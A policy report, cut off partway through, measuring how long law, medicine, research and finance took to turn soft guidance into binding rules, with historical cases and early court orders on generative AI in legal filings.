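# How long professions take to turn soft AI guidance into binding rules

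## What counts as soft guidance, what counts as a binding rule, and when does the clock start?

When a new technology arrives, advice usually comes before binding rules. A bar association might publish an ethics opinion, a medical society might adopt a set of principles, or a bank supervisor might send a letter to the firms it oversees. These documents are soft guidance, which advises conduct but carries no penalty of its own. A binding rule is a requirement from a body that has power over the people the rule covers and can punish a breach or refuse something because of it. Hardening is the change from soft guidance to a binding rule on the same conduct, and the lag is the time from a stated start date until the binding rule takes effect.

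Artificial intelligence offers an unusually good chance to measure the lag between soft guidance and binding rules, because law, medicine, academia and finance all gained access to the same product on the same day. That product was ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent text on request, which OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. The four professions have different rule-makers and worry about different risks. Comparing them requires careful definitions, because a profession can look fast or slow depending on what counts as a rule and when the clock starts.

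### Why rules run late

Lawyers who study technology call the general difficulty of keeping law current with technology the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Gary Marchant (2011) described technology as speeding up while oversight slows down, with legislatures deadlocked, agencies stalled and lawsuits moving slowly. Some problems then fall under outdated rules, and others under none. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that legislators who want to act early must choose between regulating without enough facts and doing nothing. The drafters of the US Copyright Act of 1976 tried to avoid this choice by using technology-neutral terms, but home video recorders and streaming still led to disputes they had not foreseen.

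David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the bind its best-known form in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Genus and Stirling quote his statement of it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Society can still control a technology in its early stages, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Control becomes difficult largely because firms and users build their habits and incomes around the technology and resist changes to it.

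The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma need different remedies, although *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front blog, 2018) treats the dilemma as simply a restatement of the pacing problem. A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but do little for Collingridge's dilemma, because a rule-maker acting in the first months still lacks the facts. A short lag may therefore reflect a capable institution or a premature rule, and a long one may reflect paralysis or a sensible wait for evidence.

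The historical record does not support the most pessimistic version of either idea. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that regulation often lags, "but control does catch up". For example, governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road and later cleaned them up. The article counts catching up as success only where the damage in the meantime is reversible. It also lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the kinds of risk that have proved hardest to manage. That description fits a chatbot that drafts both legal briefs and clinical notes fairly well. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both the dilemma and the pacing problem to AI, and notes that many risks of generative AI were discovered only after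 wide deployment.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Scholars disagree about what "soft law", the usual academic name for soft guidance, covers. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) calls it a residual category, defined mostly by what it is not. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), from international relations, offers a more workable scheme that sorts rules along three dimensions.

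Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the people it addresses. A US state's rule that lawyers must represent clients competently binds everyone licensed to practise there, while an ethics opinion from the American Bar Association, a voluntary national body, binds nobody. Precision is how unambiguously a rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. A journal's instruction that authors may not list a chatbot as a co-author is more precise than a university's appeal to use AI responsibly. Delegation is the authority third parties have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. Unlike a specialist society that publishes a clinical guideline, a medical licensing board can investigate a complaint and suspend a doctor.

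Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. Abbott and colleagues roughly rank the combinations, giving the most weight to obligation, then delegation, then precision. They place the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, close to the top despite its vague wording, because courts have the authority to decide what it requires. A lawyer's duty of competence is similar, since its wording is also vague and a tribunal decides case by case what it requires.

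When a new technology arrives, a profession usually has binding general duties that already cover its careless use, including careless use of a chatbot. If those duties counted as the binding rule, the lag for AI would be zero in every profession. Guidance therefore counts as hardened only when a new requirement addresses the same conduct. A comment, the explanatory text that accompanies a professional conduct rule, remains soft guidance because it helps people interpret the rule but creates no separate duty.

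This report's definition of "binding" differs from that of Abbott and colleagues on enforcement. They moved away from the view that law needs a coercive sovereign, since almost no international institution would pass that test. Professional bodies pass it easily, so this report asks whether somebody can punish a breach or refuse something because of it. This includes gatekeepers, which control access to something people need, such as a court docket, a journal, a grant or a licence. A journal's AI policy may create no legal obligation, yet an author who ignores it can lose the publication.

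A document's legal form does not always show whether it is binding. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie point out that Japan's AI Act of 2025 imposes no penalty for non-compliance. They contrast it with agriculture ministry guidelines that are nominally voluntary, but become a formal requirement in farmers' service contracts when the farmers buy smart equipment with a government subsidy. Under the test above, the Act is soft guidance, while the guidelines are binding on farmers who take the subsidy.

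### How much AI guidance has anything behind it

Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, both at Arizona State University, made what was then the largest count of AI soft law. They searched worldwide for programmes up to the end of 2019 that set expectations for AI but were not directly enforceable by government, and found 634. *How soft law is used in AI governance*, their summary for the Brookings Institution, reports that about 90 per cent of these dated from 2017 to 2019 and that the public sector created 36 per cent. *Soft law 2.0* breaks the total down by type: 344 recommendations or strategies, 158 sets of principles, 60 standards, and smaller numbers of partnerships, certification schemes and voluntary bans. Only 23 were professional guidelines or codes of conduct.

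Only about 30 per cent of the programmes, or roughly 190, publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. These mechanisms include staff training, internal committees, budgets, indicators and in-house champions, and stronger measures such as outside verification. Since measures like training are not penalties, the share of programmes with a real sanction must be well under 30 per cent.

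The review is limited as evidence about professions because its coverage ends almost three years before ChatGPT's release and professional codes make up less than 4 per cent of it. It also records what each text contained but not what happened to it afterwards, so it cannot be used to estimate the rate at which guidance becomes binding.

The more recent *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts individual provisions on general-purpose AI (models that can perform many kinds of task) in twenty jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026, including the European Union but not the United States or China. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. This figure can't be compared with the 30 per cent to infer a trend, because the units and countries differ. More tellingly, three-quarters of the binding instruments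 do not define general-purpose AI, and the careful definitions are mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where a breach has the least serious consequences.

### The steps from principle to statute

Guidance that does harden tends to pass through some or all of five steps:

1. A principle. A body states a value in general terms, as the participants in a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California did when they agreed that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm.
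2. Formal guidance. A body with standing in the profession applies the principle to particular conduct, in an ethics opinion, a supervisory letter or a recommended practice for editors.
3. Guidance with indirect force. An existing duty, such as the duty to take reasonable care, to supervise staff or to perform a contract, gives the guidance consequences that it does not carry itself.
4. A rule with a penalty. A court, licensing board, funder or supervisor requires the conduct and can act against those who fall short.
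5. A statute. A legislature writes the requirement into law, usually for more people than any one profession contains.

The third step is the hardest to place. *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) lists ways it can happen. A court in a negligence case may treat a firm's failure to follow a voluntary standard as evidence that the firm did not take reasonable care. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, may act against a company that publicly promises to follow a code and then does not. Insurers may make risk management a condition of cover, as some did for nanotechnology, and business partners may insist on certification. *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Marchant, 2021), an essay for the Carnegie Council, adds that leading journals require authors of stem cell research to show that they followed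 agreed standards.

Most of these routes have real force but no usable date. A guideline becomes evidence of reasonable care when a court first accepts it as such, which may happen years later or never. Indirect force therefore does not stop the clock, unless a gatekeeper writes the guidance into its own conditions, as the stem cell journals did. From that day, the guidance works as a fourth-step rule for everyone who submits.

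Real cases do not follow the steps in strict order. A judge can go straight to the fourth without any earlier guidance. The EU's route was more orderly. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces the AI Act's duties on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to ethics guidelines that an expert group drew up in 2019. Claims of hardening also need checking against the definition. Marchant saw an early sign of it in 2018, when California's legislature passed a resolution supporting the Asilomar principles. But a resolution of support imposes no duty on anyone, so the principles stayed about as soft as before.

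Much guidance never becomes binding. Marchant recalled in 2021 that people had insisted fifteen years earlier that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, yet the United States still had no law specific to it. Pasqua gives Australia and India as countries that have relied on voluntary AI principles and strategies without a comprehensive statute. A body can also withdraw its guidance, as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did in May 2025 with 67 documents in a single notice, or weaken it, for example by replacing an instruction with an invitation to consider. Abbott and colleagues describe similar variation among international regimes. The ozone regime went from a loosely worded convention in 1985 to a precise protocol two years later, the whaling regime changed little, and exchange-rate rules loosened when governments moved from fixed to floating rates. A fair count has to include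 guidance that has not become binding, because leaving it out would make every profession look faster than it is.

### Who can bind whom

Guidance can become a binding rule only if its author, or someone else, has power over the people it addresses. Who holds that power differs by profession.

| Profession | Bodies that mostly advise | Bodies that can bind | What the binding bodies can do |
|---|---|---|---|
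| Law | Bar associations and their ethics committees | Courts, and the bars or regulators that license lawyers | Reject a filing, impose a fine, suspend or disbar |
| Medicine | Medical associations and specialist societies | Licensing boards and health agencies | Suspend a licence, keep a device off the market, refuse payment |
| Academia | Editors' associations and publication-ethics committees | Journals, funders and universities | Reject or retract a paper, refuse a grant, discipline staff and students |
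| Finance | International standard-setters and industry groups | Financial supervisors | Fine a firm, restrict its business, withdraw its licence |

These bodies have an advantage over a government trying to regulate AI as such. Marchant (2019) notes that AI falls within the jurisdictions of many agencies and raises some risks that no agency covers. A licensing board avoids this problem because it has authority over the doctor, whatever tool the doctor uses. Similarly, Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies they mapped at national level have mandates older than general-purpose AI.

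Binding rules vary widely, however, in how many people they cover. A judge's standing order covers the people who appear before that judge, while a state supreme court's conduct rule covers every lawyer in the state. The first binding rule in a profession may apply to only a small fraction of its members, so a lag means little unless we also know whom the rule covers. In finance, the supervisor who writes an advisory letter also sends the examiners, so a bank may treat the letter as binding long before it becomes a rule.

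### Start dates and stop dates

A lag can sensibly start at any of four dates. The first is public arrival, the day the technology became available to ordinary members of the profession. This date is easy to establish and rule-makers cannot influence it, but it doesn't show when anyone noticed a problem. The second is the first documented harm, which is closer to when a rule was needed. But that date depends on somebody looking, and harms surface sooner in open court than in hospital records. The third is the first guidance, which isolates hardening in the strict sense but gives no figure where no guidance preceded the rule. The fourth is the first formal proposal, which measures only the length of the rule-making procedure and leaves out the years in which nobody proposed anything.

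The clock could stop on any of three dates. Adoption, the day a body approves the rule, is usually the easiest to find. Effect is the day the duty begins. First enforcement is the day someone first faces a consequence for breaking the rule. It shows that the rule can be enforced, but it may come late, or never if people comply. Adoption and effect can be years apart. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, notes that the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, applies to some high-risk systems only from December 2027 and to others from August 2028.

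Liu's definition of governance lag is looser. Under it, the lag ends when an institution changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not end it. Only a change in an enforceable obligation counts as hardening, because a review may close without producing a rule.

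The choice of dates can affect the measured lag more than the speed of the institution does. The AI Act took about five years from the 2019 guidelines to adoption and about seven to its general application date of 2 August 2026, but that date is three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. Unless other dates are given, lags here run from the public release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to the date the rule took effect. The start date is exact and the same for all four professions. The end date marks when people became bound by the rule, which Abbott and colleagues rightly separate from whether they comply.

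The default of counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 does not fit finance well, because it would ignore more than a decade of earlier guidance. In 2011, US bank supervisors issued guidance on the risks of relying on models, and in 2018 Singapore's central bank published principles for AI in finance. Lags in finance are therefore measured from the first guidance on the conduct in question, and the lag from November 2022 is also given for comparison with the other three professions.

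## How long did earlier technologies take?

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent researcher, made an early attempt to collect such lags. In notes from June 2013, he asked how quickly Western legislators and regulators respond to a new technology, partly because he wondered whether they could react in time to a rapid advance in AI. He distinguished regulatory delay, when a technology waits for permission, from regulatory lag, when a rule arrives after people are already using the technology. Most research he found on timing covered heavily regulated industries such as insurance, so he estimated a few lags himself, for computer hacking, high-frequency trading (in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second) and self-driving cars. He concluded that governments respond on the scale of political cycles, and that an AI takeoff lasting five years or more could escape meaningful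 political control.

Some of his cases fit the legal record better than others. For hacking, he counted decades from the "phone phreaks" of the 1960s and early 1970s, who manipulated the telephone network to make free calls, to the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. But a federal court sentenced John Draper, the best-known phreak, for fraud in 1972, Florida passed a computer crime statute in 1978, and Congress passed its first provision in 1984. For self-driving cars, he counted six years from a successful desert race in 2005 to Nevada's law of 2011. Google had lobbied for that law so that it could test its cars, which makes the case look more like his regulatory delay than his regulatory lag. He thought the first US rules on high-frequency trading did little and expected no significant regulation for years, a forecast that proved about half right.

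Branwen did not say how he chose these cases, and all three came from computing. Another participant in the online discussion where he shared the notes added aviation, at 23 years. More recently, *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* named regulatory lag as one of the most important unmeasured quantities in AI policy. It defines the lag as ending when regulators either acknowledge a new capability or pass legislation on it, so a speech can count the same as a statute.

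The six cases below are also a deliberate selection. Two come from law, two from medicine and research, one from finance and one from outside the professions. All six have dated records and eventually ended in a binding rule, so the selection is biased towards faster cases.

### Law: electronic evidence

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a stage called discovery. Once companies kept records on computers, a single demand could cover thousands of backup tapes that nobody had indexed. The committee that drafts the federal rules of civil procedure first heard about the problem in 1996 and began intensive work in 2000, according to *E-Discovery Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure Go Into Effect*, a notice from the law firm K&L Gates. The committee published proposals in August 2004, and the amended rules took effect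 on 1 December 2006.

Soft guidance arrived in the middle of this process. *The Sedona Principles after the Federal Amendments* (Allman, 2007) recounts that a working group of the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute in Arizona, met in October 2002, issued draft principles in March 2003 and published the final version in January 2004. One of the fourteen principles was that parties should make reasonable, good-faith efforts to preserve data but need not take every conceivable step. The principles gained indirect force before they were final. In October 2003 the federal judge in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a sex discrimination suit against a financial firm, relied on them in holding that a company need not generally keep every backup tape.

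The federal rules took effect about three years and nine months after the Sedona draft and more than ten years after the committee first heard of the problem in 1996.

Texas acted before either body, when the Supreme Court of Texas' *Approval of Revisions to the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure* brought in new discovery rules on 1 January 1999, four years before the Sedona draft. The provision on computer data, *Rule 196.4. Electronic or Magnetic Data* (South Texas College of Law, 1999), required a party to ask for electronic data specifically and name the form it wanted. The other side had to hand over whatever was reasonably available in the ordinary course of its business. If a court ordered extraordinary steps to retrieve more, the requesting party had to pay for them.

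Here a binding rule came before the best-known guidance and helped to shape it. Allman says that the Sedona group tacitly adopted the Texas logic on costs. The federal committee then declined to make cost-shifting mandatory, and the group's second edition, in 2007, changed its wording from the requesting party "should" bear the costs to "may".

Procedure caused much of the federal delay. *Report of the Civil Rules Advisory Committee* (Rosenthal, 2005), which the committee's chair gave to its parent body, records three public hearings, 74 witnesses and 180 further written comments on the proposals. This was quick for the committee. In 1978 it deferred a proposal to narrow the scope of discovery, and a version of that change did not take effect until 2000.

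Meanwhile, pressure on the committee was growing. Lawyers had urged it to hurry since the hearings of 1998 and 1999, and states and local courts were writing their own rules. *Electronically Stored Information* (Withers, 2006) describes the expensive failures that were also accumulating. In *Zubulake*, an employee told her firm's lawyers that she had "archived" some emails. They assumed the messages were safe in a formal archive, but she had only moved them to a folder on her own hard drive, where they were later destroyed. In a Florida case, the bank Morgan Stanley failed to produce data from thousands of scattered tapes. The judge told jurors they could assume the tapes would have hurt the bank, and they awarded the other side $1.45 billion. An appeal court overturned the award in 2007, after the new rules were in force.

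### Law: competence in technology

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct, which each state's high court or rule-setting body can adopt, change or ignore. In August 2012 the ABA's delegates amended the comment on the duty of competence to say that lawyers should keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology" as well as changes in legal practice.

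LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence* lists the jurisdictions that have adopted the comment since the vote. Delaware's version took effect on 1 March 2013, less than seven months after the vote, and Puerto Rico's on 1 January 2026. The median lag is about three years and seven months among the 39 states with a listed date, which excludes the ten states that have not adopted the comment. Half of all fifty states had adopted it by around the end of 2016, nearly four and a half years after the vote.

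These are the dates on which one piece of soft guidance spread. The amended text is a comment, so it stayed soft guidance in the states that copied it, although LawNext calls it a duty and *Navigating Technology Competence in Transactional Practice* (Johnson, 2020) calls it a requirement. Johnson also notes that scholars were debating its enforcement. In New York, the state bar association, not a court, adopted it.

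Florida went further and became the first state to require lawyers to take three hours of continuing education on technology (Hoddinott, 2019). The requirement took effect on 1 January 2017, and a lawyer who ignores it can lose good standing with the bar. This first binding rule came four years and five months after the ABA's vote. If the count starts instead from the ABA's March 1999 formal opinion on unencrypted email, the lag is nearly eighteen years.

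### Medicine: monitoring patients under anaesthesia

In the early 1980s many American anaesthetists checked an unconscious patient only about every five minutes, and some left the room while a ventilator did the breathing. Eichhorn (2020), in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, attributes the change in these practices to malpractice awards that had been climbing since the mid-1970s and a national ABC television programme about anaesthesia deaths in 1982. At Harvard's nine teaching hospitals, anaesthetists made up 3 per cent of the medical faculty but accounted for over 12 per cent of malpractice payouts.

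Eichhorn chaired the Harvard committee that responded with a set of monitoring standards in 1985. (The later *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* dates them to 1983, but Eichhorn, who gives the 1985 date, was there.) The committee deliberately skipped soft guidance. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation explained that the committee's members considered basic monitoring "mandatory, not simply suggestions or guidelines", and that each hospital would impose the standards on its own staff. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), which announced the standards, reported that its authors had expected resistance and met none. Because hospitals have power over their staff, the standards were binding from the beginning for the doctors of nine hospitals.

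The national body, the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), followed on 21 October 1986, when its delegates approved similar standards. The published text was meant to "encourage high quality patient care" (ASA, 1987), and the society could not license or suspend anyone. The standards were soft guidance, but their indirect force was unusually strong. Eichhorn says that a doctor who wilfully ignored them and injured a patient was certain to lose the malpractice suit. Islam and Auerbach, in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, report that American anaesthesia providers adopted the standards almost universally.

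Some recommendations became requirements within the same standards. In 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) only encouraged pulse oximetry, which measures blood oxygen through a sensor on the skin, because not every hospital could yet get the devices. The ASA required it in 1989.

State law took longer. Moss (1989) reports in *New Jersey Enacts Anesthesia Standards* that the state's anaesthetists began campaigning in December 1984, after discovering that machines from the early 1950s were still in use. They first asked malpractice insurers to write standards into their policies. When the insurers declined, they worked through two administrations of the state health department, while the hospital association objected to the cost. A series of accidents at one hospital then embarrassed the state, which knew little about its own anaesthesia deaths, and it demanded a reporting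 system. The regulation appeared on 21 February 1989 and gave hospitals six months to install the required equipment or prove that they had ordered it. Only five of the first 31 hospitals that a manufacturer surveyed would have complied.

New Jersey's rule came two years and four months after the ASA's vote, four years and two months after the campaign began, and about fifteen years after Aoyagi's pulse oximeter first appeared in Japan in 1974. New Jersey may not have been the first state with such a rule, because Moss mentions Massachusetts regulations already in force. Doctors who gave anaesthesia in their own offices were not covered until a 1998 law that, according to Relias Media's *Tough NJ law targets office-based anesthesia*, ended a fifteen-year battle. "Practice guidelines are helpful but they are not enforceable," Moss said in *NJ sets benchmark to regulate office anesthesia*.

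### Research: registering clinical trials

A drug company that runs ten trials and publishes only the two favourable ones can make a weak drug look strong. In 1986 the Australian cancer researcher John Simes proposed an international register in which researchers would list each trial before knowing its result. In November 1997 Congress required a public registry of trials for serious or life-threatening diseases, and the ClinicalTrials.gov website opened in February 2000. The law set no specific penalty for failing to register, so it was only soft guidance, and many companies registered few trials.

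In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that the company had concealed unfavourable trials of its antidepressant paroxetine in children. Three months later the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of editors of leading journals, announced that its members would refuse to publish trials that had not been registered at the outset. The requirement applied to trials that began enrolling patients from 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until that September to register. Between May and October 2005 the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714, according to Deborah Zarin and her colleagues at the registry.

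A statute with penalties followed in September 2007, and its broader registration requirement took effect that December. The detailed federal regulation came out in September 2016 and took effect in January 2017. The Food and Drug Administration did not send its first notice of non-compliance until April 2021.

The journals' rule took effect ten months after its announcement, seven years and seven months after the 1997 statute, and about nineteen years after Simes's proposal. If we measure to the government's first enforcement instead, the lag from his proposal is thirty-five years.

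### Finance: automated trading

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in what traders call the flash crash. Exchanges already had circuit breakers, which halt trading after a steep fall, but these triggered only if the Dow Jones index fell by at least 10 per cent, and it fell by about 9.2 per cent. On 10 June, 35 days later, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved circuit breakers for individual shares. These required exchanges to pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The rule began as a pilot covering only companies in the S&P 500 index.

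By far the shortest lag in the six cases was the thirty-five days between the harm and the rule. Branwen counted from 1998, around when high-frequency trading became feasible, and by that count the same rule took about twelve years.

The more ambitious rules took much longer:

- In November 2010 the SEC required brokers to put risk controls on clients who trade directly through their systems. Most of that rule applied from July 2011, fourteen months after the crash.
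- In 2012 the SEC ordered an audit trail of every order in the market. Brokers began reporting to it in June 2020.
- In 1989 the SEC had issued a voluntary policy on the capacity and reliability of exchanges' computers, advice from a supervisor much like the guidance on model risk that banks received in 2011. It became a binding regulation in February 2015, more than twenty-five years later, after a faulty program cost the broker Knight Capital over 400 million dollars in 2012 and a software failure halted trading on Nasdaq in 2013.

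The derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, proposed its own rule on automated trading in 2015 and withdrew it in 2020.

In Europe, soft guidance did come first. The EU's securities supervisor published guidelines on automated trading in December 2011. Germany passed a national law that took effect in May 2013, and EU-wide rules on algorithmic trading applied from 3 January 2018, six years after the guidelines and seven years and eight months after the flash crash. A committee of the European Parliament had voted in 2012 to require every order to stay open for at least half a second, but the final EU law left this out.

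Branwen was therefore wrong that little would happen in the United States, and right that the structural rules were years away.

### Outside the professions: aviation

The Wright brothers flew in December 1903. The Air Commerce Act became law on 20 May 1926, and the first federal regulations under it, which covered pilots and aircraft, took effect on 31 December that year. Branwen's correspondent reported this 23-year lag correctly.

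They are also specific to the federal government. Connecticut passed a law in 1911 requiring pilots to hold licences and owners to register their aircraft, seven and a half years after the first flight. Britain also passed its first statute on flying in 1911, although the correspondent gave the date for Britain as 1920. That year the Aero Club of America, a private association, began issuing pilot's licences that no federal law required, about fifteen years before the federal regulations.

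Aviation leaders wanted federal safety rules because they believed the public would not trust aircraft without them, so industry did not cause the delay. Opponents distrusted federal power or preferred to leave the matter to the states. In September 1925, days after the navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm over Ohio, President Coolidge appointed a board of inquiry. The board recommended federal regulation, and Congress passed a law within nine months of the crash.

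### Was the law really absent?

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, rejects the idea that technology develops without law and that law catches up later. In *The Ethics of Invention* (2016) and earlier work, she argues that the two shape each other from the start, because patents, liability and property rights influence what people build and who answers for it. The historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut adds the political objection that describing law as lagging casts scientists as the people who act and lawmakers as people who can only react, which leaves experts to decide which problems deserve attention.

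*Law Proofing the Future* starts from a similar premise but recommends that legislators hold back, whereas Jasanoff wants the public involved sooner. It argues that judges can extend general, stable law to new technologies one case at a time, and that early legislation invites regulatory capture and biased enforcement.

The cases support much of the critics' factual claim. The federal rule on documents had covered "data compilations" since 1970, according to the committee note in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 34*. Withers says that in 2000 most judges thought the existing rules were adequate for electronic discovery. Florida's courts punished Morgan Stanley without any new federal rule. The State Bar of California told lawyers in a 2015 opinion that their duty of competence could extend to electronic discovery, six years before the state adopted the ABA's comment.

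Anaesthesia supports Jasanoff's argument even more strongly, because payouts under ordinary negligence law drove Harvard to write its standards. In finance, regulation helped create the activity that later needed regulating. A 2005 SEC rule required trading venues to respect the best price displayed on other venues, which rewarded the firms that could compare prices fastest. The early American aircraft industry spent years in litigation over the Wrights' patent.

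But existing law often gave answers that were inconsistent or late. Between 2002 and 2004, federal judges produced three different tests, each with seven or eight factors, for deciding who should pay to search backup tapes. Negligence law compensated injured patients, but it did not lead hospitals to put oxygen monitors in operating theatres until the profession had specified them. The critics' argument is weakest for trial registration, because fraud law could be used against a company that misled doctors about its results, but no general duty required researchers to tell the public that a trial existed.

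The critics are right that law already applied in the years before a specific rule, and a long lag is weak evidence that nobody was protected. But the lag does measure how long people waited for a requirement that specified in advance what they had to do.

### Have the lags become shorter?

The 23 years for aviation are counted from an invention and the 35 days for the flash crash from a disaster, so comparing them doesn't show that rule-makers have become faster. If every case is counted from an early start date, whether they appear faster depends on which rule is chosen as the end point.

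These six cases cannot show whether the lag has become shorter or longer over time, because the result depends on which rule counts as the end point. If the lag is measured to the best-known rule in each case, such as the Air Commerce regulations or the federal discovery amendments, the later technology has the shorter lag in ten of the fifteen possible pairs. If it is measured to the earliest binding rule anywhere, the later technology has the longer lag in ten of the fifteen, because Connecticut's law cuts aviation's lag to seven and a half years. The start dates are not fully comparable either, since they include inventions, a proposal and a committee's first complaint.

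Lists that include only technologies with binding rules also make recent rule-makers look faster than earlier ones, even if nothing has changed. A technology that arrived in 2015 and has a binding rule by 2026 took at most eleven years to get it, and any that take longer are not on the list yet.

The same institution can also move at very different speeds. The SEC took five weeks to introduce trading pauses in individual shares and 25 years to make its computer policy binding. The federal rules committee spent more than twenty years on one discovery proposal, while another took a little over two years from publication to taking effect. Differences of that size could easily hide any general change in speed between 1903 and today.

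The table lists the cases by early start date, shown in the first column. Automated trading has three rows because its rules followed very different timetables.

| Technology and early start date | First guidance | First binding rule, and later landmark | Lag | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, US (first flight, 1903) | Aero Club's voluntary licences, 1911 | Connecticut, 1911; federal regulations, December 1926 | 7½ or 23 years from first flight; 15 years from guidance to federal rule | Airship disaster and presidential inquiry, 1925 |
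| Anaesthesia monitoring (pulse oximeter, 1974) | ASA standards, October 1986 | Harvard hospitals, 1985; New Jersey, February 1989 | 11 or 15 years from 1974; 2 years 4 months from guidance to state rule | Malpractice costs and 1982 broadcast; accidents at a New Jersey hospital |
| Trial registration (Simes's proposal, 1986) | Statute without a specific penalty, 1997 | Journals, July 2005; federal statute, December 2007 | 19 or 21 years from proposal; 7 years 7 months from 1997 to journals' rule | Paroxetine lawsuit, June 2004 |
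| Electronic discovery (problem reaches federal committee, 1996) | Sedona draft, March 2003 | Texas, January 1999; federal rules, December 2006 | About 3 or 10 years from 1996; 3 years 9 months from guidance to federal rule | *Zubulake* and Morgan Stanley; spread of state and local rules |
| Automated trading: pauses in single shares, US (1998) | None found | SEC, June 2010 | 12 years from 1998; 35 days from the crash | Flash crash, May 2010 |
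| Automated trading: exchange computers, US | SEC policy, 1989 | SEC regulation, February 2015 | 25 years from guidance | Knight Capital loss, 2012; Nasdaq halt, 2013 |
| Automated trading: algorithms, EU | Supervisor's guidelines, December 2011 | Germany, May 2013; EU, January 2018 | 6 years from guidance to EU rule; 7 years 8 months from the crash | Flash crash; Knight Capital loss |
| Lawyers' technology competence (ABA email opinion, 1999) | ABA comment, August 2012 | Florida training requirement, January 2017 | 18 years from 1999; 4 years 5 months from the comment | Adoption of the comment by about two dozen states |

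## How long has law taken with generative AI?

Law had its first binding rule on generative AI six months after ChatGPT's release, but it covered only lawyers appearing before one federal judge in Dallas. Rules for everyone who files in the state courts of New York or Florida took about three and a half years. In between, bar associations and state supreme courts issued much advice, including several amendments to professional conduct rules that changed only the comments.

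### An invented brief and the judges' orders

*Mata v. Avianca* made the problem of AI-invented citations famous. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca moved the case from a New York state court to federal court and argued that he had sued too late. On 1 March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, Mata's lawyers filed a brief citing several decisions that Avianca's lawyers could not find. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had taken them from ChatGPT, and they did not exist. When Judge Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed texts that had also come from ChatGPT.

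On 22 June 2023 Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which already required anyone who signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry first. The lawyers had also stood by the cases after Avianca questioned them. Because Castel applied an old general duty, this report does not count *Mata* as the point when law adopted a binding AI rule.

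It did work as a focusing event, a sudden and visible failure that puts a problem on rule-makers' agendas. The *New York Times* ran the story on its front page on 27 May 2023, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). Three days later Judge Brantley Starr, of the federal district court in Dallas, required lawyers in his cases to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of their filings or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. He would strike the filings of anyone who did not certify. A judge controls access to the docket, so this was a binding rule on the new conduct, with a lag of exactly six months.

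Other judges wrote their own versions, which soon diverged. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign a certificate. If AI drafted any of the language, they must certify that a person reviewed it and that the citations refer to real cases. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that federal judges in western North Carolina required a certificate that AI had not helped prepare the brief at all. It also reports that Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois withdrew his order almost a year after issuing it because he had decided it was unnecessary and slightly burdensome. A post by Yeary (2026) describes an order in which a Judge Kang tells parties to use AI only with competent training but does not make them certify that a person checked the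 result.

Some courts then adopted a single rule for all their judges. In the Northern District of Texas, Yeary reports, a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on its first page, and the judge can ask which parts the AI produced. The neighbouring Eastern District first made a rule for people without lawyers and then planned to extend it to all litigants from 1 December 2025, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. By contrast, Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema said the Alexandria division in Virginia planned no standing orders on AI, although lawyers who cited non-existent cases should expect sanctions.

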